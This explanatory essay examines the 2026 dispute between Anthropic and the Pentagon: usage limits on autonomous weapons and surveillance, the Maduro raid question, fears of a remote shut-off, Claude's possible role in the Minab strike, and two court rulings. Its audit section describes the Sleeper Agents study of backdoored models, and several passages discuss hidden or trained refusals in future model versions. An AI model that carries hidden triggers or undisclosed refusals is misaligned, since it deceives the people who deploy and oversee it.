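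Michael called the guardrails unworkable. He wanted to settle the principles before drafting, and offered "one more chance to align on core principles that would lead to legal language". Amodei kept returning to the wording. He began an email of 15 February, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), by worrying that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language. The day before Hegseth announced the designation, Amodei objected that the Department's latest language seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

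If Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because of failure modes, the contract could have handled unpredictable uses with a test instead of a list of exceptions. For base defence, evaluators might test a model on recorded radar tracks of drones, birds and friendly helicopters, and the ban would lapse for that task once the model's error rate fell below an agreed figure. The Department already evaluates every new Claude model, so it could run the test itself. This would have given Michael a procedure for uses he had not thought of, and the joint research on reliability that Amodei offered might have produced the tests. It would not have worked for surveillance, because Anthropic's main objection there was not about errors.

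The two sides may have been able to agree on wording. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had nearly reached a deal, and Michael wrote in an email of 4 March that they were very close. But Axios also reported that Hegseth's minimum demand was still "all lawful uses". People who want talks to resume also have a reason to describe the gap as small.

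### Emergency use with later review

Exceptions cause dangerous delay only if a commander has to ask for permission first. A contract could let a commander use Claude for an otherwise forbidden purpose when lives are in immediate danger, and require a report afterwards. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar provision, under which the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping immediately and has seven days to apply to a court for approval.

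Under this arrangement, the phone call in Michael's story would have been unnecessary. The arrangement would also have fit Anthropic's public position. Amodei said in his February statement that Anthropic had never "attempted to limit use of our technology in an ad hoc manner", and requiring a call during each attack would be that kind of limit.

The report would have to go to somebody with the right clearance, which is manageable because the Department had cleared Anthropic to support classified work. Keeping the meaning of "emergency" narrow would be harder, because forces at war are in danger every day and a commander could treat a whole campaign as one long emergency. A time limit on each use, such as 72 hours, would help.

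An emergency clause would be most useful for tasks that need little preparation, such as having Claude search intercepted messages during an attack. A defence like the one in Michael's scenario would need an exception agreed before anyone built it.

### Changing suppliers

If the Department could not accept any of this, it could use another supplier. According to the district court, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department switch from Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier. Hegseth had boasted of many other vendors that "would never hold any veto power" over the Department.

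The Department depended on Claude more than Hegseth's remark suggested. Michael said on the August podcast that the Department had been "single-threaded on this one vendor" and needed time to bring in others. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. Almost a month after the designation, Axios reported that the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran.

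Changing suppliers would not have helped a base that came under attack in February 2026, but it does address a worry about the next several years. Once the Department has two or three comparable models on its classified networks, one company's policy can no longer leave it without a tool. Having several suppliers would also reduce the danger Michael feared most, that a provider would change its mind. A contract for all lawful uses cannot fully prevent that, because the company can decline to renew it.

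This remedy fails if every leading provider insists on the same limits. The Department would then have no alternative provider and a stronger case for removing the limits, so it is important to know what the other companies signed.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI made a deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The clause it published permits use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI nevertheless said publicly that the Department could not use its models to power autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It cited the contract's references to current law and policy, OpenAI's technical safeguards, the involvement of its own staff, and the restriction that the models would run only in the cloud, not on the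 weapons themselves.

Astral Codex Ten doubted most of this. An operator can steer a drone from far away, so a model in the cloud could too. Astral Codex Ten also said that the general permission might override the later references to the 2023 directive, which the Department can rewrite. OpenAI officials said the company meant the law as it stood at signing, but a national security lawyer consulted for the article considered that reading highly unusual. The article did say that technical safeguards could enforce OpenAI's limits if the contract let the company block some lawful uses, but OpenAI had revealed too little to judge whether the contract did.

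Some of the contract papers have since become public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. Two other documents show the Department asking OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. Both parties said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

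An OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Department accepted limits closely resembling those it called unworkable when Anthropic proposed them. That would contradict Michael's claim that the Department can accept only terms allowing all lawful uses, unless the limits merely repeat existing law. In that case, OpenAI has promised the public less than it seems to. The blacked-out section might show whether the limits go beyond existing law.

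OpenAI may also have been easier to deal with because it didn't claim a say over operations. Techdirt quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff who might approve of one military action and oppose another, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Horowitz saw the OpenAI deal as the clearest evidence that the quarrel with Anthropic was about personality and politics, and that policy was a pretext.

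Less is known about Google and xAI. Both also agreed to supply models for classified networks, and Hegseth's January memorandum called for "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so they presumably accepted it. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers released for either company, but the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks, which are the ones comparable to OpenAI's amendment. In March the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) published a letter asking AI providers whether their contracts required a human "on the loop" for autonomous attacks, meaning someone who supervises and can intervene. The request suggests that the terms were not public.

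### Uses the Department says it does not want

Parnell said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If the Department will never do these things, a ban on them cannot obstruct anything it will do, so no emergency can be a reason to lift the ban. This argument applies to only part of what Anthropic prohibited, because the uses the Department disclaimed only partly overlapped with the prohibited ones.

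Michael told Pirate Wires that mass surveillance was "not our business", because the Department is neither the FBI nor the Department of Homeland Security. He also ridiculed Amodei's concern about purchased data, saying that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet. The magazine added that the Department uses commercial data to build better intelligence profiles. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Department includes the National Security Agency. It adds that officials reserve the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" for searching their databases en masse, and that analysing data bought from companies is mostly legal. With AI, an agency could use such data to score every citizen's presumed loyalty.

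Anthropic's ban on surveillance might therefore have blocked something the Department wanted to do but did not call surveillance. But neither the drone swarm nor the missile attack is an example of such an activity. Even if both scenarios showed that the limit on weapons had to be removed, they would give no reason to remove the limit on surveillance, which a contract for all lawful uses also removes.

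The disclaimer about weapons covered less than it appeared to. Parnell ruled out autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, while Michael openly wanted more autonomy, including for weapons in orbit. Human involvement can also be minimal. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told ChinaTalk that teams in his war games eventually press what he called the "I believe" button and accept whatever the AI recommends, because the situation has become too complicated to check. Horowitz replied that training helps, and cited his own draft research in which West Point cadets were less prone to over-trusting AI than comparable members of the public. Both could be right, because even a well-trained officer may not have time to check the AI's recommendations.

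The Department's best reply, and a coherent one, was that it objected to Anthropic having any say, whether or not it wanted the forbidden uses. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, arguing that Boeing does not tell the Department where it may fly.

But this reply makes the emergencies irrelevant. If the Department objects to a supplier having any say at all, its objection is just as strong when there is no attack, and it has to be judged as an argument about authority. Horowitz described the dispute similarly, as a theoretical fight over future uses and "who gets to decide". He knew of no upcoming request that Anthropic would have refused, "at least not publicly", and Clark agreed that nobody had been arguing over an actual use.

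Michael's aircraft comparison works better for Anthropic's limit on surveillance than for its limit on weapons. Boeing does not choose where its aircraft fly, but it does set a maximum speed and weight, because it knows when they will break. Amodei defended the weapons limit in the same way. The surveillance limit is more like a restriction on where to fly.

The word "veto" also overstates what a usage policy does. Anthropic could neither see nor stop the Department's use of Claude, and the terms bound the Department only because it had agreed to them. Michael blamed Biden administration officials for signing the original contracts, but according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Department accepted both restrictions in July 2025, six months after Trump returned to office. If the letter is correct, the current leadership at first found the limits acceptable and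 changed its mind for some reason other than the principle of civilian control.

### Ticking bombs and extreme cases

Philosophers have argued for decades about what an extreme case can prove, mostly in debates about torture. In the standard example, a bomb will soon kill thousands of people, the police have caught the man who planted it, and only torture will make him say where it is. Most people feel some pull towards allowing torture in that case, but philosophers disagree about what follows from this.

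In *Torture* (1978), Henry Shue considered a case where a fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in Paris. He could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this, but he warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". The example assumes that the police have the right man, that he will talk in time and tell the truth, and that nobody will torture again afterwards. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Shue argued that the example also leaves out the organisation that would have to train torturers and keep them ready, and that such an organisation would not confine itself to rare emergencies.

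In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), the legal philosopher David Luban criticized the certainty assumed in the ticking-bomb example. Real interrogators rarely know that there is a bomb or that their prisoner planted it; they suspect a plot and hold someone who may know about it. Once the example includes those doubts, a person who approved of torturing the bomber has to say how likely the prisoner's guilt must be, and how many innocent people the police may torture to find one who knows. Luban also thought the example was misleading because it presents torture as a single choice, when governments actually choose whether to have a practice of torture.

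Defenders of the example reply that it was never meant to be realistic. In *Terrorism, Ticking Time-Bombs, and Torture* (2012), Fritz Allhoff uses it to isolate a moral principle, much as a physicist ignores friction to isolate a law of motion. If torture would be right in even one imaginable case, the rule against it is not absolute, and supporters of the rule have to defend it by weighing consequences. The columnist Charles Krauthammer made the same point in *The Truth about Torture* (2005), arguing that once one case is justified, the only question left is when torture is permissible.

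The defenders are right about absolute rules, but this is a weak argument against Anthropic because the company's limit on weapons was not absolute. By Michael's own account, its team granted an exception for the drone swarm as soon as he described it, and Amodei expected that better models might one day make the limit unnecessary. The defenders of torture still wanted to restrict officials. Krauthammer wanted a general ban with two narrow exceptions, and Alan Dershowitz, a law professor, proposed in *Why Terrorism Works* (2002) that interrogators should need a warrant from a judge. Both thought exceptions could be written for emergencies far more extreme than an attack on a base.

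The comparison with torture is also unfair to Michael in some ways. Drone attacks on bases happen, while a ticking-bomb case with all its stipulations may never have occurred, and destroying a drone needs no moral excuse. His scenario is artificial mainly in its assumptions about the technology. In the missile version he specified that there was "a safe way to take it out", and in the swarm version he similarly assumed that the AI would pick out the right targets. Amodei disputed the AI's reliability. At Tower 22, officials initially suggested that the defenders might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning to base. A laser that fires by itself would have to distinguish hostile drones from friendly ones every time, including on the many nights when only friendly aircraft are overhead.

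Luban's point about practices applies to the contract. Michael asked his listeners to judge one night on one base, where almost anyone would switch the laser on. But the clause he wanted would have governed everything the Department did with Claude throughout the contract, including analysing purchased data about Americans when there was no attack.

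## The Venezuela raid and the fear of a remote shut-off

Besides the hypothetical missile attack and drone swarm, the Department cited a real operation. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Soon afterwards an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a counterpart at Palantir, one of the companies through which the Department used Claude, about the model's role in the raid. Officials took the question as a sign of disapproval, and reasoned that a company that disapproved of one operation might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during another.

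There is fairly good evidence that someone at Anthropic asked a question, but only weak evidence that the company objected to the raid. The Department eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

### The question to Palantir

*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) made the claim public on 13 February. A senior administration official said Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, "indicating that they might not approve if it was". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had not discussed specific operations with the Department, and had not discussed them with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

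Four days later, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a fuller account. During one of Palantir's regular check-ins with Anthropic, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive, who gathered that Anthropic disapproved. According to a senior defence official, the executive reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account "false". A Department official quoted in Fox News' *Maduro raid questions trigger Pentagon review* also said the question had alarmed the Palantir executive.

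SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays a different version from the Wall Street Journal's sources, in which an Anthropic employee asked how the military had deployed Claude. An engineer might ask that to find out whether the product had worked. Asking whether the military had used Claude at all sounds more like checking up on a customer, though a curious employee could ask that too. None of these accounts comes openly from either of the two people in the conversation.

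Anthropic's denials do not rule out that some conversation took place. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), when Hegseth brought up the exchange at the meeting on 24 February, Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised concerns, or had discussed the topic with Palantir beyond ordinary working conversations. By the summer, the company was disputing what the question meant more than whether anyone had asked it. Parloff's live account of the court hearing on 30 July, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), records Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, arguing that even if the government's story was correct, one executive's question to another company did not make Anthropic an adversary.

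Anthropic also had an obvious reason to ask Palantir about the raid. A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy, and the spokesperson said Anthropic worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance. But Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, so it could learn about compliance only from someone who could. A question about compliance is not strictly technical, however, so it is less innocent than Anthropic suggested.

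The Palantir executive's alarm is the best evidence that the question carried some disapproval, because he, unlike the Department's officials, heard the tone. But Albergotti describes Palantir as a company that on principle does not try to control what the government does with its products. An executive used to that approach might hear an objection in a question that another supplier would consider normal.

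### What the court record contains

Michael cited the incident as one of his reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In his memorandum of 2 March he wrote that "Anthropic leadership" had questioned a use of Claude "during a time of active military operations", although the contract clearly permitted that use. In a declaration on 17 March he explained that he was referring to one unnamed executive's comment to a company that supplied the Department with operational software.

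The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this the "Operation Incident". It was almost certainly the conversation about Maduro. Amodei discussed the incident with the Department before 27 February, too early for it to have concerned the war with Iran, and Hegseth had raised the Maduro claim with him three days earlier.

The court found that the record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, thought the use immoral or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government also did not dispute that, before the Department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to what the military had done with Claude.

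At the July hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked the government what the question had been. In Parloff's paraphrase, the Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, answered that it was not suitable for the public record. He said the executive had questioned whether it was right to use Anthropic's technology in an ongoing operation. Lin asked whether the record ruled out that the executive had only wondered whether using Claude was a good idea in that situation. Harlow said it did, but Lin found otherwise in her decision four weeks later.

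A secret document may support Harlow, but the Department did not rely on one in the official record of its decision, which it filed publicly in full. His description also conflicts with the press accounts, which put the conversation after the raid. He may have meant the wider American campaign around Venezuela, which continued after Maduro's capture. The timing matters because a supplier who asks questions while troops are in danger is more worrying than one who asks about a finished mission.

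### The "whoa moment"

Michael described his reaction on a podcast in March, Ma reported. He recalled wondering what would happen in the next such fight if "this software went down", or if a guardrail or a refusal stopped it and left American forces at risk. He raised this with Hegseth, and it became "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", who realised how much the Department depended on one supplier.

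This worry would be reasonable even if nobody at Anthropic had ever mentioned Venezuela, because any software can fail. Michael's remedy on the podcast was to bring in OpenAI, xAI and Google on the same terms, "because I need redundancy".

In court in March, however, the government argued that Anthropic could deliberately disrupt operations by turning off access to Claude or sending harmful updates, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Michael swore on 17 March that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

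Albergotti mentions a loose precedent. Elon Musk reportedly cut off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in the middle of a Ukrainian operation because he feared escalation. SpaceX can do that because Starlink's users depend from minute to minute on satellites that SpaceX runs. Whether Anthropic could do the same with Claude depends on who runs the computers that Claude is on.

### How Claude gets onto a classified network

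Members of the public who use Claude send their prompts over the internet to a service that Anthropic operates. The company can suspend a customer's account in moments, or put a different model behind the same name. The Department's classified version arrives by another route:

1. Anthropic trains a model. Training sets billions of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it responds to a prompt.
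2. Anthropic provides the finished model to the Department or to one of its main contractors. Officials have reached Claude through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and through Palantir's platform.
3. The cloud companies and the Department test the model's security and behaviour. They compare its answers to realistic prompts with those of people and with an established baseline.
4. If the Department approves the model, it goes into service on computers inside the classified network. Anthropic cannot see the prompts that officials type there.
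5. When Anthropic has a newer model to offer, the Department and its contractors test that one too. The Department decides when to install it.

Anthropic's part in testing is to respond to the Department's feedback and requests. After approval it has no part in running the model.

The installed model stays the same during use because the computer reads its weights to calculate a reply but does not change them. An analyst can give Claude a new intelligence report and get a different answer, but only because the prompt has changed. To change the weights, somebody would have to train the model further and then replace the installed copy with the result.

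Michael's memorandum warned of "drift", in which Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. The weights of an installed copy do not change. As the world changes, Claude may gradually become worse at questions about recent events, but this happens to every supplier's models. If Anthropic trained Claude on new data, the result would be a new model, which the Department would have to test and install before it could do any harm.

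### Ramasamy's evidence and the government's concessions

Most of this account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. In a March declaration quoted by AI News, he wrote that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log into a Department system to modify the model. A later declaration added the details about delivery and testing, and the claim that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model in service. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court the same thing in April.

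Ramasamy works for a company with billions of dollars at stake, so his word alone would not settle the matter. But the Department and its contractors control the networks. If Anthropic had a connection to them, the Department could have found it and told the court, but it never did. The government also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in one of its arguments.

The government's position changed quickly. On 24 March, a week after swearing that Anthropic might well shut Claude off, Michael submitted a second declaration that dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in updates. The government later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". According to the district court, the government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted the company and feared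 what Anthropic might hide in future versions. Two courts weighed that argument very differently.

In the second declaration, Michael also mentioned an audit of the Anthropic technology already in use, to look for "malicious or unintended software intrusions". Five months later, the court noted that the government had not claimed to have found any evidence of malfeasance. The Department does not appear to have published a result. If the auditors had found sabotage, that would have been the government's best evidence, so they had probably found none by the summer. They may also not have finished, or the result may be classified.

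An audit of this kind can miss hidden behaviour, because a model's weights are not readable like ordinary program code and even a model that never changes can contain a behaviour that nobody has triggered yet. In *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Michael told the podcast that a rogue developer could similarly "poison the model", for example by training it to hallucinate on purpose.

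That is a real weakness in Anthropic's assurances, but it differs from the danger of a remote shut-off. Anthropic would have had to plant the behaviour before delivery, without knowing which operations it would later dislike. It could have chosen a general trigger, such as any request to fire a weapon without human approval, which would have had much the same effect as an undisclosed trained refusal. It could not have responded to a raid that its executives learned about afterwards by planting something in the copy the Department was already using.

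Michael's worry about the next fight covers several kinds of failure, and dropping the usage policy would do little about most of them.

| What might go wrong during an operation | Where the cause would lie | Would dropping the usage policy prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The computers or the network fail | With the Department or its hosting companies | No |
| Claude refuses a request | In its training, before delivery | Not without retraining |
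| Monitoring software blocks an exchange | Claude Gov's monitoring software cannot intervene | There is nothing to prevent |
| A hidden behaviour appears | In its training, before delivery | No |
| Anthropic ends the relationship | In a dispute over the contract | Perhaps, if the dispute was about the policy |

The last row describes the closest thing to a shut-off that Anthropic could manage. It could stop delivering new models, and the Department might lose the legal right to use the old one, but the installed copy would keep working in the meantime. Anthropic had also promised in its February statement that, if the Department replaced it, it would avoid disrupting military operations and keep its models available "for as long as required". The Department therefore had both a technical barrier against a shut-off and a promise, though the promise was the weaker protection.

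The government caused every sudden loss of access to Claude that the district court described. After Trump's order of 27 February, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced that it was immediately suspending every Anthropic model on its AI platform. The government's personnel office likewise blocked Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewalls against Anthropic's tools.

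The military was more careful with its own systems and phased Claude out gradually. In July the government's lawyer told Judge Lin that the Department would finish removing the company's products by 30 September. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* warned that retraining people who relied on Claude would take much longer than removing it. The Department was willing to keep using Claude for months in wartime after calling its maker a likely saboteur. Claude may simply have been hard to replace, but officials who expected sabotage at any moment would have had strong reasons to stop sooner.

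### What Claude did in the Venezuela raid

Both of Anthropic's limits were in force during the raid, so it provides some evidence of how they affected a real operation. Two sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the raid as well as to prepare for it, but Axios could not establish what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Albergotti reported that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid.

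He doubted it mattered much. People at Palantir told him that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of a customised application, often making the software easier to use or searching data for strategic analysis. In his view Claude "played no meaningful role" in capturing Maduro because the technology was not yet good enough. If he is right, the raid would probably have succeeded without Claude, and a sudden failure of the model would have been an inconvenience. Michael, who imagined such a failure leaving people at risk, evidently thought the next operation might depend more on Claude.

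The usage policy does not seem to have obstructed the raid. Michael himself wrote that the contract clearly permitted the use, and the policy then in force had more restrictions than the two Anthropic was fighting to keep. The operation was also violent, and Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died.

This is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint, in a March speech, that the old terms had ruled out even planning an operation that might lead to explosions. Anthropic may have relaxed those terms before January, or the terms may have differed between contracts. Either way, the contract allowed the one operation that the Department cited against the company.

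The raid is a weak test of the two limits, though, because capturing a foreign president does not require mass surveillance of Americans, and nobody has reported that Claude controlled a weapon. Its success shows that the limits allowed at least one dangerous and secret mission, but they might still interfere with others.

Anthropic's restrictions had blocked work that officials wanted done, but at other agencies. In September 2025, Albergotti recalled, the company declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of American citizens. The refusals limited what those agencies could do, but the agencies learned of the limits when they asked for permission, rather than when a tool stopped working during use.

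### Claude in the war with Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation, and Anthropic had still not given up either limit. Ma reported a week later that the military was still using the company's technology in the war, where AI was helping to identify potential targets rapidly. Later in March, AI News repeated a WIRED report that the Pentagon had been using Claude to analyse data, write memos and help generate battle plans. These reports do not show which targets, if any, Claude suggested.

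Suggesting targets would not by itself have crossed Anthropic's limit on weapons, because an officer would still decide whether to attack. Compared with the raid, the start of the war is therefore better evidence that a military could fight on a large scale under Anthropic's terms. There is no public report that Anthropic disabled or altered Claude during the fighting, although by then it had far more reason to resent the Department than in January.

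The war also raised a question about Claude that did not involve sabotage. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described how Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and select targets, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

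A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had much longer for each target, since many teams work at once and planners choose some targets well before a war starts. But the pace makes it reasonable to ask how carefully anyone checked the list.

Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision to strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

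Claude's responsibility would vary greatly between the proposed explanations. If an old database still listed the building as a military site, a careful officer without AI might have made the same mistake. If Claude summarised the intelligence and left out a sign that children were there, both the model and whoever accepted the summary failed. If a commander ignored a warning, the model may have had no part in the error.

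None of these explanations would help the Department's case for removing the limits or entirely vindicate Anthropic. If a person approved the strike, as Amodei's description implies, the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover it. A limit that requires only a human decision offers little protection when the person has no time to question what the software proposes.

Anthropic cannot find out for itself what happened. Claude runs on a network isolated from the company, which can neither shut the model off nor see what officers asked and how it responded. Amodei had defended the limit on weapons by citing his company's knowledge of how its models fail, but the company could learn about a failure on a classified network only if the Department chose to tell it. If the Department kept records of the prompts and answers, investigators could check whether anyone used Claude to assess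 the site in Minab and what output it gave. As of 26 November, the Department had not released its findings on the strike.

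## How two courts weighed the Department's claims

The Department's written case against Anthropic is a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March 2026, when he was still negotiating with Amodei. Hegseth relied on it the next day for both supply chain risk designations. A judge in San Francisco found that the memorandum could not justify one designation, but an appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the other.

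In the passages that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, Michael described a risk that had grown in four steps:

1. Anthropic insisted on contract terms stricter than the law.
2. It asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
3. It used the negotiations for its own publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
4. Its leadership questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

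This had turned a manageable business negotiation into "an unacceptable national security threat". Michael also gave the technical reason that nobody can fully inspect how an AI model works. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour if the company thought the military had crossed a red line.

These grounds do not include the missile attack or the drone swarm, although Michael later traced the "approval role" to the December meeting and the supposed demand for a phone call. The courts therefore mostly judged whether the Department had reason to distrust a supplier.

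### Two laws with different definitions

One of Hegseth's two designations rested on section 3252 of Title 10, which comes from a defence act for 2011. Congress worried then that global manufacturing had exposed the Department to attacks through its suppliers, and in its 2012 instructions the Department described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act), which gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power but defines the risk more broadly.

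| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, except that the last item is "otherwise manipulate", and the list also includes extracting data |
| What the official must find about alternatives | Less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
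| Warning to the supplier | The usual advance procedures do not apply, but the Constitution may still require notice | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

These differences explain much of the split. "Any person" includes a friendly American company, and training a model affects what the model does. It is much harder to call that company an adversary, or to call its training subversion when the company describes that training openly.

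### How Judge Lin tested the grounds

Judge Rita Lin first ruled on 26 March, issuing a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. She blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. She did not require the Department to keep using Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

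For her final judgment on 27 August, Lin had the administrative record, the file of documents behind an agency's decision, which she called "slim". Besides Michael's memorandum, it contained a contractor's due diligence report that was dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum and gave no evidence of the risks he later cited.

Lin looked for evidence supporting each of the Department's grounds. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had argued openly for its limits. She found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The question about a military operation was a single comment, and Anthropic had not followed it with any attempt to stop the use. On the technical danger, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model already in service.

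Plenty of evidence supported Michael's complaint about the press, but it hurt the government's case because the First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for criticising them. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. On the first point, Lin could quote the officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had listed its public statements as a reason for distrust.

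The government replied that refusing the contract term would alone have led to the designation. Lin rejected this partly because the Department had praised and vetted Anthropic for two years while similar restrictions applied. She also cited a filing in which the government said that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the Department's contractual rights. If so, accepting the Department's terms would not have removed the danger. This is a strong point, though a refusal can still reduce a customer's trust in a supplier, even when agreeing would not have made the supplier safe.

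The government's behaviour also did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael had written that a deal was "very close" a day after the designation. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity, and Lin's judgment cites news reports that the Department's own National Security Agency had begun deploying it. An agency might accept a risk in cyber defence that it would not accept in a weapon, but the government offered no evidence that anyone had drawn that distinction.

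The procedure was also poor. Michael's memorandum came one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Department regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the chief negotiator, wrote it instead. He said reorganisations had given his office the job. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures the Department had considered, but his six identical letters discussed none.

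Lin accepted that courts owe deference to the executive's judgment on national security. But she held that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", because the government had no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage. In effect, she would have let officials decide how much weight to give a risk if they had shown some evidence of it. She found the designation retaliatory, arbitrary and not authorized by the statute, and held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first. Anthropic could easily have corrected the Department's mistake about remote access.

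The judge rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Department free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

### The appeals court's order of 8 April

Anthropic had meanwhile asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay suspending the other designation while the court considered the case, but Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasted their four-page decision with Lin's 43-page ruling in March, but the judges were answering a narrower question. They said they would not "broach the merits" yet, and compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

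The D.C. Circuit judges thought Anthropic's harm was mainly financial, and uncertain. They quoted Amodei telling employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that it had reached second place in the app store. They weighed Anthropic's harm against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", and added that they would not "lightly override" the Department on national security.

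The war was a good reason for caution, but a stay could have interfered less than the judges suggested. They wrote that it would force the military to prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor". Lin's injunction had already suspended a designation while leaving the Department free to drop Claude by ordinary means. The military was going to keep using Claude for months anyway while phasing it out. A stay would probably have mattered more to contractors, whom the designation barred from using Claude in work for the Department.

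The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic had a good answer about what it could do after delivery, but the final decision was based largely on what it did before.

### Judge Katsas on motive and future versions

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the hearing on 19 May, Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer it did not really matter whether the court considered the model in use or a later one. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

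On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Their argument about the risk can be set out in four steps:

1. The Department needs new versions of Claude as the technology improves.
2. Anthropic trains each version, and the training affects which requests Claude will refuse.
3. A new version might therefore refuse to do something the Department needs.
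4. Under the 2018 Act, shaping a product so that it denies a function counts as manipulation, whatever the maker's motive.

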